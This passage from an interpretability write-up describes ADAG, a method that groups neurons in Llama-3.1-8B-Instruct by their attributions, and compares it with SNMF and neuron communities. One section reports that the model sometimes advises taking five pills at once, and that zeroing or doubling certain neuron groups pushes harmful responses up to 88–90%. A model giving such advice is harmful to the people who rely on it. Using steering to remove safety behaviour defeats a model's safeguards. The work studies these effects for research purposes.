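The input list gives the estimated contribution of each earlier token $x_i$ to the neuron's activation $h$. The output list gives the neuron's estimated contribution to the score $y_j$ of each likely next token.

Most descriptions of neurons rely on the words around the token where the neuron fires, but these words are often not enough. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. Neurons can also affect predictions at later positions. More than half of the time, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position than the prediction.

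To compare two neurons, ADAG computes the cosine similarity $a$ between their input lists and the cosine similarity $b$ between their output lists. It replaces negative values with zero and takes the harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$. If two neurons respond to the same words ($a = 0.9$) but push the output in opposite directions ($b = -0.5$), their score is 0, whereas an ordinary average of $a$ and $b$ would give 0.2. ADAG averages the scores over all the prompts in which both neurons belong to the circuit, then uses spectral clustering to group the neurons so that those in different groups have little similarity. The researchers choose the number of groups by hand.

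With 64 groups for the state-capitals task, almost no pairs of neurons within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% of pairs when k-means clustered the same lists. However, the groups were not sharply separate. Their silhouette score was only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a high score means that neurons are much closer to their own group than to any other.

Language models then describe each group's inputs and outputs. Another model used the descriptions to predict the numbers in the lists for eight groups that people had chosen earlier. Automatic descriptions did about as well as an expert's for inputs (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and better for outputs (0.81 and 0.65). The comparison is somewhat biased towards the automatic descriptions, because the researchers kept the best of 20 for each group.

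Removing the groups one at a time gave results similar to those of the earlier manual analysis. The model normally answers the question about Dallas with "Austin", with a probability of 96.5%. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", it answered "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. Removing the same group for the corresponding question about California changed the answer from "Sacramento" to "California". Without the group "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7%, and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Removing most of the other groups individually had little effect.

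### Steering harmful medical advice

Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to investigate a prompt to which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sometimes gives dangerous advice. A user in a hurry complains about the model's "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left over and has forgotten which to take next, and the model sometimes recommends taking all five at once. The researchers traced circuits for more than 150 variants of the prompt and divided the neurons into 20 groups. They then set each group's activations to zero or doubled them while the model wrote 50 responses to the original prompt. Without this steering, 28% of the responses were harmful.

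| Group label | Neurons | Harmful when set to zero | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The "pills safety redirect" group behaves as its label suggests. Removing its 13 neurons made most responses harmful, but also raised the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%. The group that responds to the word "ridiculous" has the opposite effect on harmfulness. Across the prompt variants, harmful responses were also less common when the safety group contributed more, and more common when the "ridiculous" group contributed more.

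Some of the other labels are misleading. Removing the "medication safety deflection" group reduced harmful responses to zero, although its label suggests that removing it would increase them. The group also contributed more on prompt variants with fewer harmful responses, a correlation that wrongly suggested it made the model safer. The labels come from attributions, which are estimates, and only the intervention revealed the mistake.

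The percentages also depend on who judges the responses. Chowdhury and colleagues, who discovered the prompt, used a different judge and counted only 5.5% of unsteered responses as harmful. The comparison between groups is more informative than the absolute rates.

### Comparison with SNMF

| Method | What it groups | Layers | Overlap between groups | Scale | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
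| SNMF | Neurons that fire together in stable proportions | One at a time | Yes | 100 to 400 features per layer, mostly from about 200 sentences | Steering with groups, including the weekday neurons |
| Neuron communities | Neurons that matter for the same predictions | Up to 30 | Only between values of $\gamma$ | Thousands of groups from 10 million prompts | Removing a group, and removing everything else in its layers |
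| Four-neuron sums | Neurons whose output directions add up to a transcoder feature | One | Yes | Two features from one prompt | Ablating neurons on that prompt |
| K-means on activations | Tokens on which one neuron is active | One | Each token has one cluster, but clusters can share neurons | 16 clusters for each of 50 neurons | None |
| ADAG | Neurons with similar inputs and effects in a circuit | All | No | 20 or 64 groups for one task | Setting groups to zero or doubling them |

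SNMF allows groups to share neurons and assigns each neuron a weight, whereas communities and ADAG groups are unweighted lists of members. Researchers can use communities and ADAG groups to trace a computation through many layers, and these groups give stronger evidence about particular predictions. ADAG must start from a task, while the other methods can start from a collection of text.

The steering tests for SNMF most resemble doubling an ADAG group. Shafran and colleagues did not test how well the model predicts with a group removed, or with only that group kept and the rest of the layer removed. Running the three community tests on SNMF groups would show how many are necessary or sufficient for ordinary predictions. The tests should also measure predictions at later tokens, since some groups may store information that the model uses only there.

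A researcher might also be able to combine the two approaches by multiplying each activation by its slope before factorising, so that the matrix records how much each neuron mattered on each token. These products can be positive or negative, which SNMF can handle. The resulting groups could overlap. Stacking several layers into one matrix, as Ecco does with activations, would also let a group span multiple layers, like the "an" community.
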